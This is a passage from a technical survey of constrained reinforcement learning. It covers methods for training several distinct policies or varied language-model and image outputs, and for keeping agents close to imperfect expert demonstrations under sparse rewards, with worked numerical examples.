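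When exploration only serves learning, a separate phase for coverage makes more sense. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* describes an initial phase without reward, which can precede training on several tasks. Adamczyk and Kamoski likewise propose EVE as preparation for tasks with sparse rewards, either to collect data or to provide a starting policy. After this phase, the designer can drop the coverage requirement and train the agent for return alone.

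Constraining the returned policy is the right choice when the task itself requires coverage, as with a patrol robot or the search-and-rescue work that Jain and colleagues suggest. However, each run of such a task usually has to cover the area by itself, and a constraint on the average visitation distribution does not ensure this.

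## How can several policies or answers be required to differ?

A designer may want several different solutions to one task, rather than a single policy with even coverage. For example, a rover that has learned three routes to its goal can switch to another when a rockfall blocks the first. Training the same agent several times often fails to produce different solutions. In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained five agents in a simple maze with rewards in four places, changing only the random seed, and all five behaved much alike.

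### Constraining the difference or the return

Sun and colleagues train policies one after another and make novelty the constraint. Each new policy π solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to D(π, π_j) ≥ δ for every earlier policy π_j,

where D measures how much two policies differ and δ is the threshold. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, exchanged the two roles. They look for a set of policies that solves

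maximise Diversity(π₁, …, π_n) subject to J_r(π_i) ≥ αJ* for every i,

where J* is the best attainable return and α is a fraction such as 0.9.

A novelty constraint ensures that the policies differ, but later ones may perform badly once the good alternatives have run out. With a near-optimality constraint, every policy performs well, but they may hardly differ if the task has only one good solution. These guarantees hold only if the learner meets its constraint.

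Whether it is better to constrain return or novelty depends on what the set of policies is for. A backup route is useless if the rover usually crashes on it, so a minimum return makes sense for backup routes. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) constrains novelty because it also studies games with several players. Stable strategies in such a game can have very different payoffs, and a minimum return would exclude some that other players may still use.

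The fraction α also works only if returns are positive, as *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) mentions when describing this approach. The rover's returns are negative, so if its best return is −0.10, an α of 0.9 sets the required level at −0.09, which no policy can reach. The designer would have to set the level directly, for instance at −0.11.

### The shape of a novelty constraint

The set of policies that satisfy a novelty constraint is usually not convex, so a mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable. Suppose an existing policy flips a fair coin to decide which side of a rock the rover passes, and a new policy must pass on the left in nearly all episodes or in nearly none. Always passing on the left and always passing on the right both satisfy this rule, but choosing between them with equal probability gives the same average visits as the existing policy. On a plot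 of two measurements, the acceptable points lie outside a disc, and the midpoint between two points on opposite sides can be the disc's centre.

The guarantees for convex target sets do not extend to non-convex ones. For a non-convex set, ApproPO's weighted sums give the distance to the smallest convex set that contains it. If the target set is all the points outside a disc, that convex set is the whole plane, so ApproPO would accept every policy, including an exact copy of the earlier one.

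A minimum return does not cause this problem, because it is an ordinary limit on one total, but the difficulty is then in the objective. Making policies as different as possible usually means maximising a convex function, which can have several peaks, and a learner may stop at a low one. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this applies to a popular diversity reward, which is higher when a policy visits states that make it easy to identify. They add that the lower peaks may be nearly as good in practice. In the basic form of their own algorithm, the diversity reward depends only on earlier policies and stays fixed while the next one trains. Each round is then an ordinary CMDP, although solving every round perfectly may not give the most diverse set.

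Some novelty measures avoid the problem altogether. Zhou and colleagues use the *cross-entropy*

D(π, π_j) = E_π[−Σ_t log π_j(a_t | s_t)],

which is large when the new policy takes actions that the earlier one would seldom take. Because π_j no longer changes, −log π_j(a | s) is a fixed number for each state and action. D is therefore an expected sum of per-step terms, exactly like a cost, and D ≥ δ is an ordinary CMDP limit with the sign flipped. Suppose the only decision is at a fork, where the earlier policy goes left with probability 0.9. Going left then scores 0.11 and going right scores 2.30, so a threshold of 1.2 makes the new policy go right about half the time.

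This holds only while the earlier policy stays fixed. If all the policies train together, both arguments of D change and the constraint is no longer linear. The measure can also give misleading scores. If the earlier policy chose left and right with equal probability, every new policy would score 0.69, even a copy. If the earlier policy never took some action, that action's score would be infinite, so a new policy could meet any threshold by taking it once in a million episodes.

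The KL divergence is a more familiar choice, and equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the new policy's own actions. Zhou and colleagues avoid it because a learner could raise it just by acting less randomly, which usually harms learning. It is also a convex function of the new policy's visits, so requiring it to be large would make the target set non-convex again.

### Training under a novelty constraint

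Sun and colleagues argue against the alternative of adding novelty to the reward as a bonus with a fixed weight. They argue that an untrained network already differs from every trained policy, and that good policies resemble one another more than they resemble random behaviour. A bonus therefore pushes the agent away from good behaviour from the start, whereas a constraint has no effect until the agent comes too close to an earlier policy.

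They measure a policy's novelty as its distance from the nearest earlier policy, based on the actions the two would take in the same states. Their threshold is the average difference between policies trained from different random seeds. In their most successful method, an episode ends as soon as the agent's average novelty so far drops below the threshold. The check can start after a grace period, for example 20 steps, because good policies may have to start with similar actions.

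Ending the episode deters copying only if the agent would have earned more by continuing. On the rover's grid, where every step brings a penalty, it would encourage copying, because the rover could avoid further penalties by imitating an earlier policy.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. For each robot they trained ten ordinary policies, then ten new ones that had to differ from the first ten and from each other. The table gives the average returns.

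| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,292 | 2,196 | 1,127 |
| Novelty bonus with a fixed weight | 1,253 | 1,992 | 1,091 |
| CPO | 1,681 | 2,082 | 1,194 |
| Ending episodes early | 2,536 | 2,282 | 1,875 |

Surprisingly, adding the novelty constraint raised the return on Hopper. The ordinary agents tended to get stuck in the same mediocre solution, jumping as far as possible and ending the episode there, and the constraint ruled this solution out. A designer can't expect such a gain if the first policy is already close to the best, and returns fell when Sun and colleagues set the threshold too high.

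A Lagrange multiplier could in principle enforce the cross-entropy limit of Zhou and colleagues, but they argue that its large, noisy bonus would distort the task, so they filter trajectories instead. If a trajectory is sufficiently unlikely under every earlier policy, the agent receives its normal reward. Otherwise it receives only a bonus for differing from the policies that the trajectory resembles. This is stricter than a limit on the average, because an agent can no longer copy an earlier policy in half its episodes and compensate by differing strongly in the rest. The constraint also remains compatible with lotteries, since a lottery between two policies that always pass the filter will always pass it too.

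Zhou and colleagues prove that M rounds produce M different optimal policies if M sufficiently different ones exist and the learner solves every round exactly. The proof also assumes fixed-length episodes, non-negative rewards and a positive return on every trajectory of an optimal policy.

In one test, an agent could go to any of four landmarks. The best landmark gave 30% more reward than the largest but was an eighth of its size, and of the methods compared, only the paper's method learned to reach it. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, four rounds of the method produced four visibly different winning strategies on each of two maps, while four ordinary training runs produced two on each.

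A third game lets two players eat apples safely or catch a monster together, with a penalty for a player who meets it alone. Over 20 rounds, ordinary training found only the apple strategy. With the filter and all its bonuses, training also produced pairs that waited for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and pairs that chased it, which was the best strategy. When the only bonus was for unusual actions, the players never learned to chase the monster. They also needed a bonus for reaching situations where a model trained on earlier policies predicted the rewards badly.

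Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, apply the constraint in every state, so a new policy may not take any action whose likelihood under an earlier policy exceeds a threshold. They want fallback behaviour for when a path is blocked, and in a small maze their agent got past a blockage by backtracking and using the alternatives. But if every route passes through the same doorway, the rule may forbid later policies from going through it.

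### One policy at a time

Training policies in sequence makes each round simpler. Ten policies trained together have 45 pairwise constraints, whereas the last of ten trained in sequence has nine. But an early policy may leave too little room for later ones to differ enough.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that if policies are trained one at a time with half the distance threshold, their total return is at least as high as that of the best set trained jointly under the full threshold.

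Any two policies in the joint set are at least δ apart, so a new policy can be closer than δ/2 to at most one of them. When the sequential method starts its fourth round, its three earlier policies therefore exclude at most three of the joint set's four highest-return policies. At least one is still available, so the fourth round can achieve at least the return of the joint set's fourth-best policy. The same argument applies to every round.

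It requires exact solutions and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which cross-entropy does not obey. Fu and colleagues' own algorithm guarantees only that training ends near a point where small changes no longer help.

### Pushing near-optimal policies apart

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train all the policies at once under a near-optimality constraint. They describe each policy by its expected features ψ, the average of its feature vectors φ over time, and maximise

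½ Σ_i min_{j≠i} ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖².

Each policy thus tries to move away from its nearest neighbour. If *j* is that neighbour, policy *i* receives the diversity reward

φ(s, a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j).

This is a reward from apprenticeship learning with the sign reversed, so it makes policies differ instead of making them alike. Suppose the features record whether a standing robot's left and right feet touch the ground. If policy A averages 0.9 for the left foot and 0.7 for the right, and policy B averages the reverse, A earns 0.2 for each step with its left foot down and loses 0.2 for each step with its right foot down. A therefore learns to stand on its left leg, and B learns to stand on its right. If the two policies were identical, the reward would be zero everywhere, and only chance differences could make them begin to diverge.

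One policy trains on the task reward alone and supplies the estimate of J*. Each of the other policies has a multiplier that shifts weight to the task reward when that policy's return is below αJ*, and to the diversity reward when it is above. In the experiments, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg and with its legs spread. Zahavy and colleagues do not prove that the constrained method converges, and the known convergence proof covers only the minimisation of convex functions.

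Another version sets a target distance ℓ₀ and multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target and −7 at twice the target, so policies that are too far apart move back together.

Too much difference between policies can be a drawback when the set exists only to train one of them. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses several follower policies to explore for a leader policy. An upper limit on each follower's KL divergence from the leader keeps their exploration useful to the leader, and a separate reward keeps the followers from becoming too similar to each other. This upper limit is a convex constraint, unlike a lower limit.

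### Why constrained methods can still find little variety

Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested DOMiNO on robot-arm tasks that can be solved in several quite different ways. When five policies had to learn to press a button, often all five pressed it with the same part of the robot. The part varied between training runs, so the learner could find other solutions, but within a run the policies differed only in the details of one solution.

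Braun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to exploration. Penalties for collisions create regions of low return between the good solutions, and an agent that explores through small random changes seldom crosses these regions. The near-optimality constraint does not create this barrier, because picking one of two near-optimal policies at random is also near-optimal. But the agent can only pick from policies it has already learned.

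One method starts with an evolutionary search over whole movements, which can jump from one kind of solution to another. It then trains policies on a mixture of new experience and the best recorded movements. Across four tasks and five runs per method, this gave 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest alternative at similar returns. Without a diversity objective, the policies became alike again even when trained with the recordings.

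The results also depended on the estimate of J*. Braun and colleagues set it to the best return any policy had achieved so far, so the requirement tightened gradually. Results were worse when the estimate started at the best return from the initial search, apparently because the task reward then dominated before the policies had diverged.

### Varied answers from a language model

A language model is already a lottery over answers, so a designer can ask for variety within this one distribution instead of training several models. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) state the problem as

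maximise H(π) subject to E_π[r(x, y)] ≥ R,

where H is the entropy of the answers *y* to a prompt *x*, *r* is a reward model's score and R is the average score after ordinary RLHF. They call their method QEMPO. Entropy measures how widely one distribution spreads, not how far it is from another, so this problem is convex. Its solution is

π(y | x) = exp(λr(x, y))/Z(x),

where λ is the multiplier of the quality constraint and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal scores are equally likely. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the exponential by the original model's probability for the answer, so it favours whichever good answers that model already preferred.

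Without the original model's probabilities, only the score can make bad answers unlikely. If a prompt had ten good answers with a score of 1 and a million bad ones with a score of 0, λ would have to be about 13.7 for the good answers to have a combined probability of 90%. A nonsensical answer that the reward model wrongly scored at 1 would be as likely as each good one.

Pan and colleagues trained four small models. In the table, diversity is an average over wording, meaning and sentence structure, and GPT-4o scored the quality.

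| Model | Diversity, original | Diversity, RLHF | Diversity, QEMPO | Quality, original | Quality, RLHF | Quality, QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 41.3 | 40.4 | 42.9 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 41.3 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 5.32 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.3 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 7.78 | 7.90 | 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.5 | 38.0 | 39.2 | 7.67 | 7.80 | 7.84 |

QEMPO gave more varied answers than RLHF on every model. Its quality advantage on the two larger models is within the variation between runs, so on those models it increased variety without measurably reducing quality.

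However, the experiments do not enforce the quality constraint. Pan and colleagues fix λ in advance instead of adjusting it until the average score reaches R, so the method is a reward with an entropy bonus. Quality can therefore fall during training. With a variant that also limits the KL divergence from the original model, the largest Llama model's quality was 7.31, lower than before training.

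During training on mathematics problems, the model's entropy rose too far and its reward collapsed. When a wrong answer earned nothing, the model could still improve its objective by making its answers more random. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers made training stable. The resulting model did about as well on a single attempt as one trained with RLHF, but was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, especially on harder problems.

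### Images that converge at constant entropy

In image generation, the entropy of the policy can miss a loss of variety completely. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, study flow models, which turn random noise into an image in many steps. During reinforcement learning, the network predicts the average result of each step, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a preset variance *v*. The entropy of a step with *d* dimensions is

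(d/2) log(2πev).

This formula doesn't depend on the network, so training can change where each step leads but not its entropy. A minimum entropy is therefore either always met or never met. The entropy of the whole sequence of steps is also constant, but the user sees only the last image, and a network can make every sequence end in nearly the same image without changing the noise at each step.

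Tan and colleagues observed this in Flux Dev, an image model, by generating 100 images for each of 85 prompts. They compared the images using features from DINO, a network trained to recognise visual content. After reinforcement learning, the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, fell from 5.14 to 2.82.

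They therefore measure entropy in the feature space of an image-recognition network and add it to the reward. They call these additions constraints, but each has a fixed weight and no threshold. One version used a weight of 0.10 and features from PickScore, the network that also supplied the reward. It raised the Vendi score to 6.41 and kept about half of the improvement in reward. Another version, with a weight of 0.03, left the Vendi score at 3.61, well below the original model's.

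### Different in what respect?

The choice of features also determines which model looks more varied. Tan and colleagues trained one of their methods twice with the same weight, once using DINO features and once using PickScore features. The model trained with DINO features looked more varied when Vendi scores were computed with DINO (6.88 against 5.44), but less varied when they were computed with CLIP, another image network (3.94 against 7.33).

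Policies have the same problem. Fu and colleagues compare routes across a small grid from the top-left to the bottom-right corner. Two zigzag close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge. People would call the two diagonal routes similar, but the routes take different actions in the same places. One action-based measure puts the difference between them at 1/2, but the difference between a diagonal route and the edge route at only 1/8. In a football simulation, a team can even score as highly diverse because one idle player far from the ball moves at random.

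Comparing visited cells also ignores distance. Two routes that share no cells with a third both count as completely different from it, even if one runs right beside it. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the visited states are, which gives 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the one along the edge. Someone still has to choose which coordinates to compare. When Braun and colleagues tried a method that rewards policies for being easy to tell apart, the robot varied its joint angles in empty space without affecting the object. For the button task, they included the contact forces between the button and each part of the robot, so that pressing the button in a new way would count as different.

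High diversity scores can also be too easy to reach. Zhou and colleagues found that five ordinary training runs on a simulated humanoid already scored 0.965 out of 1, leaving almost no room to show an improvement.

For the rover's backup routes, even a sensible distance between visited cells may be the wrong measure. Two routes could be far apart for most of the way and still use the same narrow pass, where one rockfall would block both. To protect against rockfalls, a designer should record which passes each route uses and require that no pass appears in all of them.

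## How can an agent be held close to an expert when rewards are sparse?

Suppose an agent must make 20 choices between left and right, and receives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random finds the reward about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt returns zero, whether it contains one mistake or nineteen, so the agent can't tell which attempts came close.

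Even a poor copy of an expert does far better. An agent that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.8 succeeds in about one attempt in 87, and one with probability 0.9 succeeds in about one in eight. Those successes are frequent enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the agent from there. The kind of constraint Miryoosefi and colleagues have in mind would keep the agent in the region where the reward is. The designer has to decide how to measure closeness to the expert and how close the agent must stay.

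### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng require the agent's feature expectations μ(π), its expected discounted feature totals, to lie within ε of the expert's, μ_E. To see why this keeps the returns close, suppose the true reward in state *s* is **w**·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and **w** is an unknown weight vector of length at most 1. A policy's return is then **w**·μ(π), and

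|**w**·μ(π) − **w**·μ_E| ≤ ‖**w**‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second uses the limit on the length of **w**. With a discount factor of 0.99 and features between 0 and 1, each total can reach 100, so an ε of 1 is a small loss.

To find such a policy, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms starts from any policy and repeats three steps:

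1. Subtract the current mix's feature expectations from the expert's, and use the differences as reward weights. The agent then earns more for whatever the expert does more of.
2. Train a policy on this reward and measure its feature expectations.
3. Blend the new policy into the mix in the proportion that comes closest to the expert.

The algorithm stops when the length of the difference is less than ε. Arbital's explanatory article *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the other version using a classifier. In each round, one program finds a classifier that separates the expert from all the policies so far, and the learner then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

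Suppose an expert driver spends 60% of every trip in the right lane and 40% in the middle lane, and the first policy always drives in the middle lane. The expert's averages minus the policy's are 0.6 for the right lane and −0.6 for the middle lane, so the next policy always drives in the right lane. Using the right-lane policy for 60% of trips and the middle-lane policy for the rest matches the expert's averages, although each trip stays in one lane and the expert uses both lanes on every trip.

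Whether feature matching helps with sparse rewards depends on the features. If the only feature in the task with 20 choices records success, the agent still has to find the whole sequence by chance. If there is a feature for each correct choice, the agent gets some reward for its first correct choice and can learn the sequence piece by piece.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. With one feature per region and only a few demonstrations, the agent came close to the expert's return. An agent that repeated the expert's recorded action where one existed and otherwise acted at random needed far more demonstrations. However, the method used a complete model of the grid to compute the best policy for each reward, so the experiment did not test exploration.

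They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced all of them, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The match was close for the careful style, where both the driver and the policy spent 60% of the time in the right lane and had almost no collisions. It was less close for the reckless style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy spent 32%.

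### Missing features and bad experts

The guarantee weakens if the true reward includes something that the features miss. Suppose this part is worth at most *e* per step, positive or negative. Over a whole run it adds up to at most e/(1 − γ) for the agent and the same for the expert, so their returns can differ by as much as

ε + 2e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and *e* = 0.05, the second term is 10. More training or more demonstrations would not reduce it.

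Adding features reduces this error, but estimating the expert's averages then takes more demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 180 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. Syed and Schapire prove a bound for their method under which the number less than doubles, and they believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's. A designer who is unsure which features matter can therefore include many without needing far more demonstrations.

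Syed and Schapire also tested learning from bad experts, again in a driving simulator. One expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. Feature matching reproduced both rates exactly. Their own algorithm, which relies on the designer to say whether more of each feature is good or bad, drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It drove the same way without an expert, so the improvement came from the designer's knowledge, not the demonstrations. A fast expert who ignored collisions was more useful, because the algorithm kept the expert's speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

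If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including it twice, once with its sign reversed. When every feature appears in both forms, the agent again has to match the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

### Comparing actions or trajectories

A designer without a good list of features can compare the agent's actions with the expert's. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

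D(π, π_E) = E[Σ_a π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_E(a | s))],

where π_E is the expert's policy and the average runs over the states that the agent visits. If the expert goes left at a fork 90% of the time and the agent goes left half the time, the divergence there is 0.51. Like the cross-entropy, it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the expert never takes. This measure requires the expert's action probabilities in every state the agent reaches, including states that the expert never visited.

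*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares where two trajectories go, and can leave actions out altogether. Let x and x′ be random points from the agent's trajectory and y and y′ random points from the expert's. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where *k* is a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 for identical points and close to zero for distant ones.

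Suppose the expert visits positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the agent visits 0 and 2. The average similarity is 0.568 within the agent's trajectory, 0.803 within the expert's and 0.587 between the two. The squared MMD is therefore 0.568 − 2 × 0.587 + 0.803, or about 0.20. If the agent's second position were 10 instead of 2, the squared MMD would be 0.50. The value is lower for 2 because 2 is nearer the expert's positions. Comparing only which cells were visited would not distinguish the two cases.

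At position 100 the result would still be 0.50, because the kernel is practically zero in both cases. An agent far from the expert therefore gets no indication of which way to return. A wider kernel extends the range but makes small differences harder to detect. MMD also ignores the order of visits, so a trajectory that visits the expert's positions in reverse has a distance of zero.

MMD is closely related to feature matching. It is the largest difference between the agent's average and the expert's average for any function in a certain family. For a Gaussian kernel like the one above, these are smooth functions of limited size. If the true reward belongs to this family, the agent's average reward per step is within the MMD of the expert's. The designer no longer has to list the features, but the bound requires a reward that doesn't change too abruptly from one position to the next. Sparse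 rewards often change abruptly, for instance when one cell gives a reward of 200 and its neighbours give none.

### When a fixed limit cannot work

Experts are often imperfect, and a fixed limit on the distance to an imperfect expert may be both too tight and too loose. The table shows this for the earlier task with 20 choices, with a demonstrator that makes each choice correctly with a certain probability. It gives the KL divergence per choice from this demonstrator to an agent that is always right and to one that chooses at random.

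| Demonstrator's accuracy per choice | Demonstrator's success rate | Divergence of perfect agent | Divergence of random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With the best of these demonstrators, a limit of 0.2 rules out random behaviour but permits perfect behaviour. With the worst, any limit that permits the perfect agent also permits the random one. An untrained agent already meets such a limit, so the constraint has no effect and the agent can find the reward only by chance.

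A tighter limit does guide the agent, but it also caps the agent's accuracy. If the demonstrator's accuracy is 0.8 and the limit is 0.037, the agent can reach an accuracy of at most 0.9. Over a long sequence, that raises the success rate from the demonstrator's 1.2% to at most 12%, so the agent will still fail in most attempts.

### Guidance that fades

A designer can avoid this problem by holding the agent close at first and releasing it later. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, do this with an algorithm called LOGO, short for "Learning Online with Guidance Offline". Each round has three steps:

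1. Among the policies within a KL divergence of δ from the current one, find the policy with the highest predicted return.
2. Among the policies within a KL divergence of δ_k from the result, find the one closest to the demonstrator.
3. If the average return is higher than over the last ten rounds, reduce δ_k, for example by 5%.

LOGO thus limits how far the agent can move towards the demonstrator in each round, but never requires it to stay within a set distance of the demonstrator. In the task with 20 choices, the improvement step has no successes to learn from at first, so the guidance step moves the agent towards the demonstrator. Once the agent's accuracy reaches 0.8, a batch of 20,000 steps, the size used in most of the paper's simulations, contains about 11 successes. The improvement step can then learn from these, the return rises, and the guidance fades.

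Rengarajan and colleagues prove that guidance helps as long as the demonstrator's actions are better on average than the agent's in every state. Once this is no longer true, guidance can do harm, which they bound by a term proportional to δ_k. But the proof wrongly treats a limit of δ_k on the KL divergence as the same limit on the difference in action probabilities. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows the probability of an action to change by about 0.07. The harm should therefore be bounded in terms of √δ_k, which still vanishes as the guidance fades, but more slowly than δ_k.

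When the demonstrator's policy is unknown, LOGO trains a classifier on recorded data to estimate the probability *B* that a state-action pair comes from the demonstrator and not from the agent. It then uses −log *B* as the pair's cost. This cost is 0.11 for a pair that the demonstrator produces nine times as often as the agent, and 2.3 for a pair that the agent produces nine times as often as the demonstrator.

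The researchers tested LOGO on four simulated machines. Three were walking or running robots that received rewards only after moving 2 or 20 units from the start. The fourth was a double pendulum on a cart, rewarded only at the end of each episode. The demonstrators were partly trained policies, recorded for between 183 and 5,000 steps. LOGO performed nearly as well as an agent trained with the original, frequent rewards. The same learner without demonstrations made little progress, and pure imitation at best equalled the demonstrator. POfD, which adds a fixed-weight bonus for resembling the demonstrator, stayed below LOGO because the bonus kept influencing the agent until the end of training. DAPG, which first copies the demonstrations and then keeps using them during training, beat LOGO on one of the four tasks.

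A further experiment on the hopping robot isolated the effect of fading. When the researchers never reduced δ_k, the agent ended up performing about as well as the demonstrator. When they delayed the first reduction to round 500 or 1,000, the return started to rise as soon as the reductions began. This is good evidence that always keeping an agent close to a mediocre demonstrator limits how well it performs.

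Guidance can even come from a demonstrator that fails at the task. In one experiment, a small wheeled robot had to reach a point up to a metre away without hitting an obstacle. Its demonstrator had learned in a simple simulator with no obstacle and no distance sensor, and it almost always crashed, with an average return of −0.88 out of a maximum of 1. The agent trained with LOGO still learned to reach the target and avoid the obstacle, both in simulation and on the real robot. It learned to drive to a point from the demonstrator and to avoid the obstacle from the penalty for collisions.

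### A tolerance around each demonstration

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards*, keep a fixed limit and measure closeness by MMD. Their method, TOPO, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy several times and compute each trajectory's squared MMD to the nearest demonstration.
2. Give each visited state-action pair a distance *D*, the average over the trajectories that pass through it.
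3. Subtract σ × max(D − δ, 0) from the reward for that pair, where δ is the tolerance and σ a penalty weight.
4. Update the policy with a standard learning algorithm.

With a tolerance of 0.2, a pair with a distance of 0.15 gets no penalty, leaving only the ordinary reward, while a pair with a distance of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.3σ. Wang and colleagues call σ a Lagrange multiplier, but the published algorithm never adjusts it, so it acts as a fixed weight.

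Comparing whole trajectories removes a weakness of feature matching. In the highway example, a trip spent entirely in the middle lane is far from a demonstration that uses both lanes, so an agent that chooses randomly among single-lane trips no longer counts as matching the expert. Using the nearest demonstration also lets the agent follow any one of several experts, such as one who passes a rock on the left or another who passes it on the right, without reproducing their average.

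TOPO can also replace its worst demonstration when the agent produces a trajectory with a higher return. This moves the region around the demonstrations towards better behaviour, so an imperfect expert may limit the agent less. But the agent must first find a better trajectory, either within the tolerance or outside it despite the penalty.

In one experiment, an agent in a maze of 26 by 36 cells had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure for a single reward of 200. TOPO beat an agent that imitates its own best runs, even though that agent also started with the demonstrations. TOPO did about as well as PPO+D, a simpler method that mixes demonstrations into the training data. But on two simulated robots that earned rewards only after moving 1 or 10 units, TOPO learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO+D and two other methods. The comparison did not include LOGO, so it does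 not show whether a fixed tolerance or fading guidance works better.

### Few demonstrations and no recorded actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It works poorly in states that the recordings don't cover, and small errors can lead the agent into such states. On the rover's grid, a recorded route between the corners covers less than a quarter of the cells. On about two trips in five, the rover slips in a direction it didn't choose and may end up in a cell with no recorded action.

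A measure based on KL divergence has the same gap, because computing it also requires knowing what the expert would have done there. LOGO's classifier estimates this from similar states. MMD can still measure how far the rover is from the route, but it doesn't show which action would bring the rover back, so the agent has to learn that by trial and error.

Sometimes the expert's actions aren't recorded, as when a robot learns from a video of a person. Abbeel and Ng's method already works with states alone, as long as the features don't involve actions. *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents another method that needs only states, called POSG. It uses MMD between visited positions to measure how far each of the agent's trajectories is from the demonstrations. Each trajectory gets a weight that falls exponentially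 with this distance, and POSG combines the weight with the trajectory's return. A state-action pair then gets a bonus based on the average of this combined value over the trajectories that contain it, so actions that tend to occur in successful, expert-like trajectories get a larger bonus. Wang and colleagues report that a single demonstration can be enough.

Demonstrations can also omit part of the state. Each simulated machine's state consisted of 11 to 17 numbers, and Rengarajan and colleagues hid 3 to 7 of them in the demonstrations, choosing ones that mattered for performance. LOGO still performed well but took longer to train.

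### When the agent is its own expert

Without an expert, an agent can use its own best trajectories as demonstrations, but it may settle for the first modest success. Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*. The player finds two keys, each of which opens only one door. Using them on the nearest doors brings small rewards quickly but leaves no keys for the doors that lead to the next level. An agent that imitates only its highest-scoring runs therefore keeps using its keys on the nearest doors.

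Guo and colleagues instead store the best known trajectory to every distinct place the agent has reached, including places that brought no reward. In each episode the agent picks a stored trajectory that either has a high score or leads to a rarely visited place, follows it and then acts randomly from its end. When the agent picks by rarity, a place with one visit is ten times as likely to be chosen as a place with a hundred. While following a trajectory, the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 each time it reaches one of the next few places on it, so it can skip some and take a slightly different path.

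Suppose every mistake in the task with 20 choices sends the agent back to the start. An agent that could always return to its furthest point would need two tries on average for each choice, or about 40 in all instead of a million. This works because only correct choices lead to new places. If mistakes did too, the agent could end up storing trajectories to a million places.

The method beat the previous best scores for up to five billion frames of training on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, another difficult game. It used no human demonstrations, but it needed a way to tell whether two places were the same, such as comparing the player's position on the map.

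Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, use an agent's own past trajectories as a constraint. Their method, POSE, trains a team of agents, each with a memory of its best trajectories to one region. Every new trajectory should have a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of at most δ from the nearest one in memory. A separate step pushes the agents apart so that they don't all settle for the same modest reward.

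POSE assumes that trajectories with higher returns lie within some finite distance of the stored ones. For a Gaussian kernel this is always true, because the squared MMD can't exceed 2. The more important condition is that they lie within the chosen δ, which the designer can't check before finding them. The penalty is also more abrupt than TOPO's. With a δ of 0.2, a trajectory at a distance of 0.21 incurs a penalty of 0.21 times the weight, while TOPO's penalty for a pair at that distance would be 0.01 times the weight.

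In a maze with an apple worth 2 and a treasure worth 10, POSE learned to reach the treasure. Four of the five other methods earned at most the apple's reward. The fifth, which gives a bonus for visiting rarely visited places, also found the treasure, but it learned less steadily and spent much of its time in unhelpful places. The team's second step probably matters a lot here, since staying close to past trajectories alone would favour the apple.

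### Imitating subject to a minimum return

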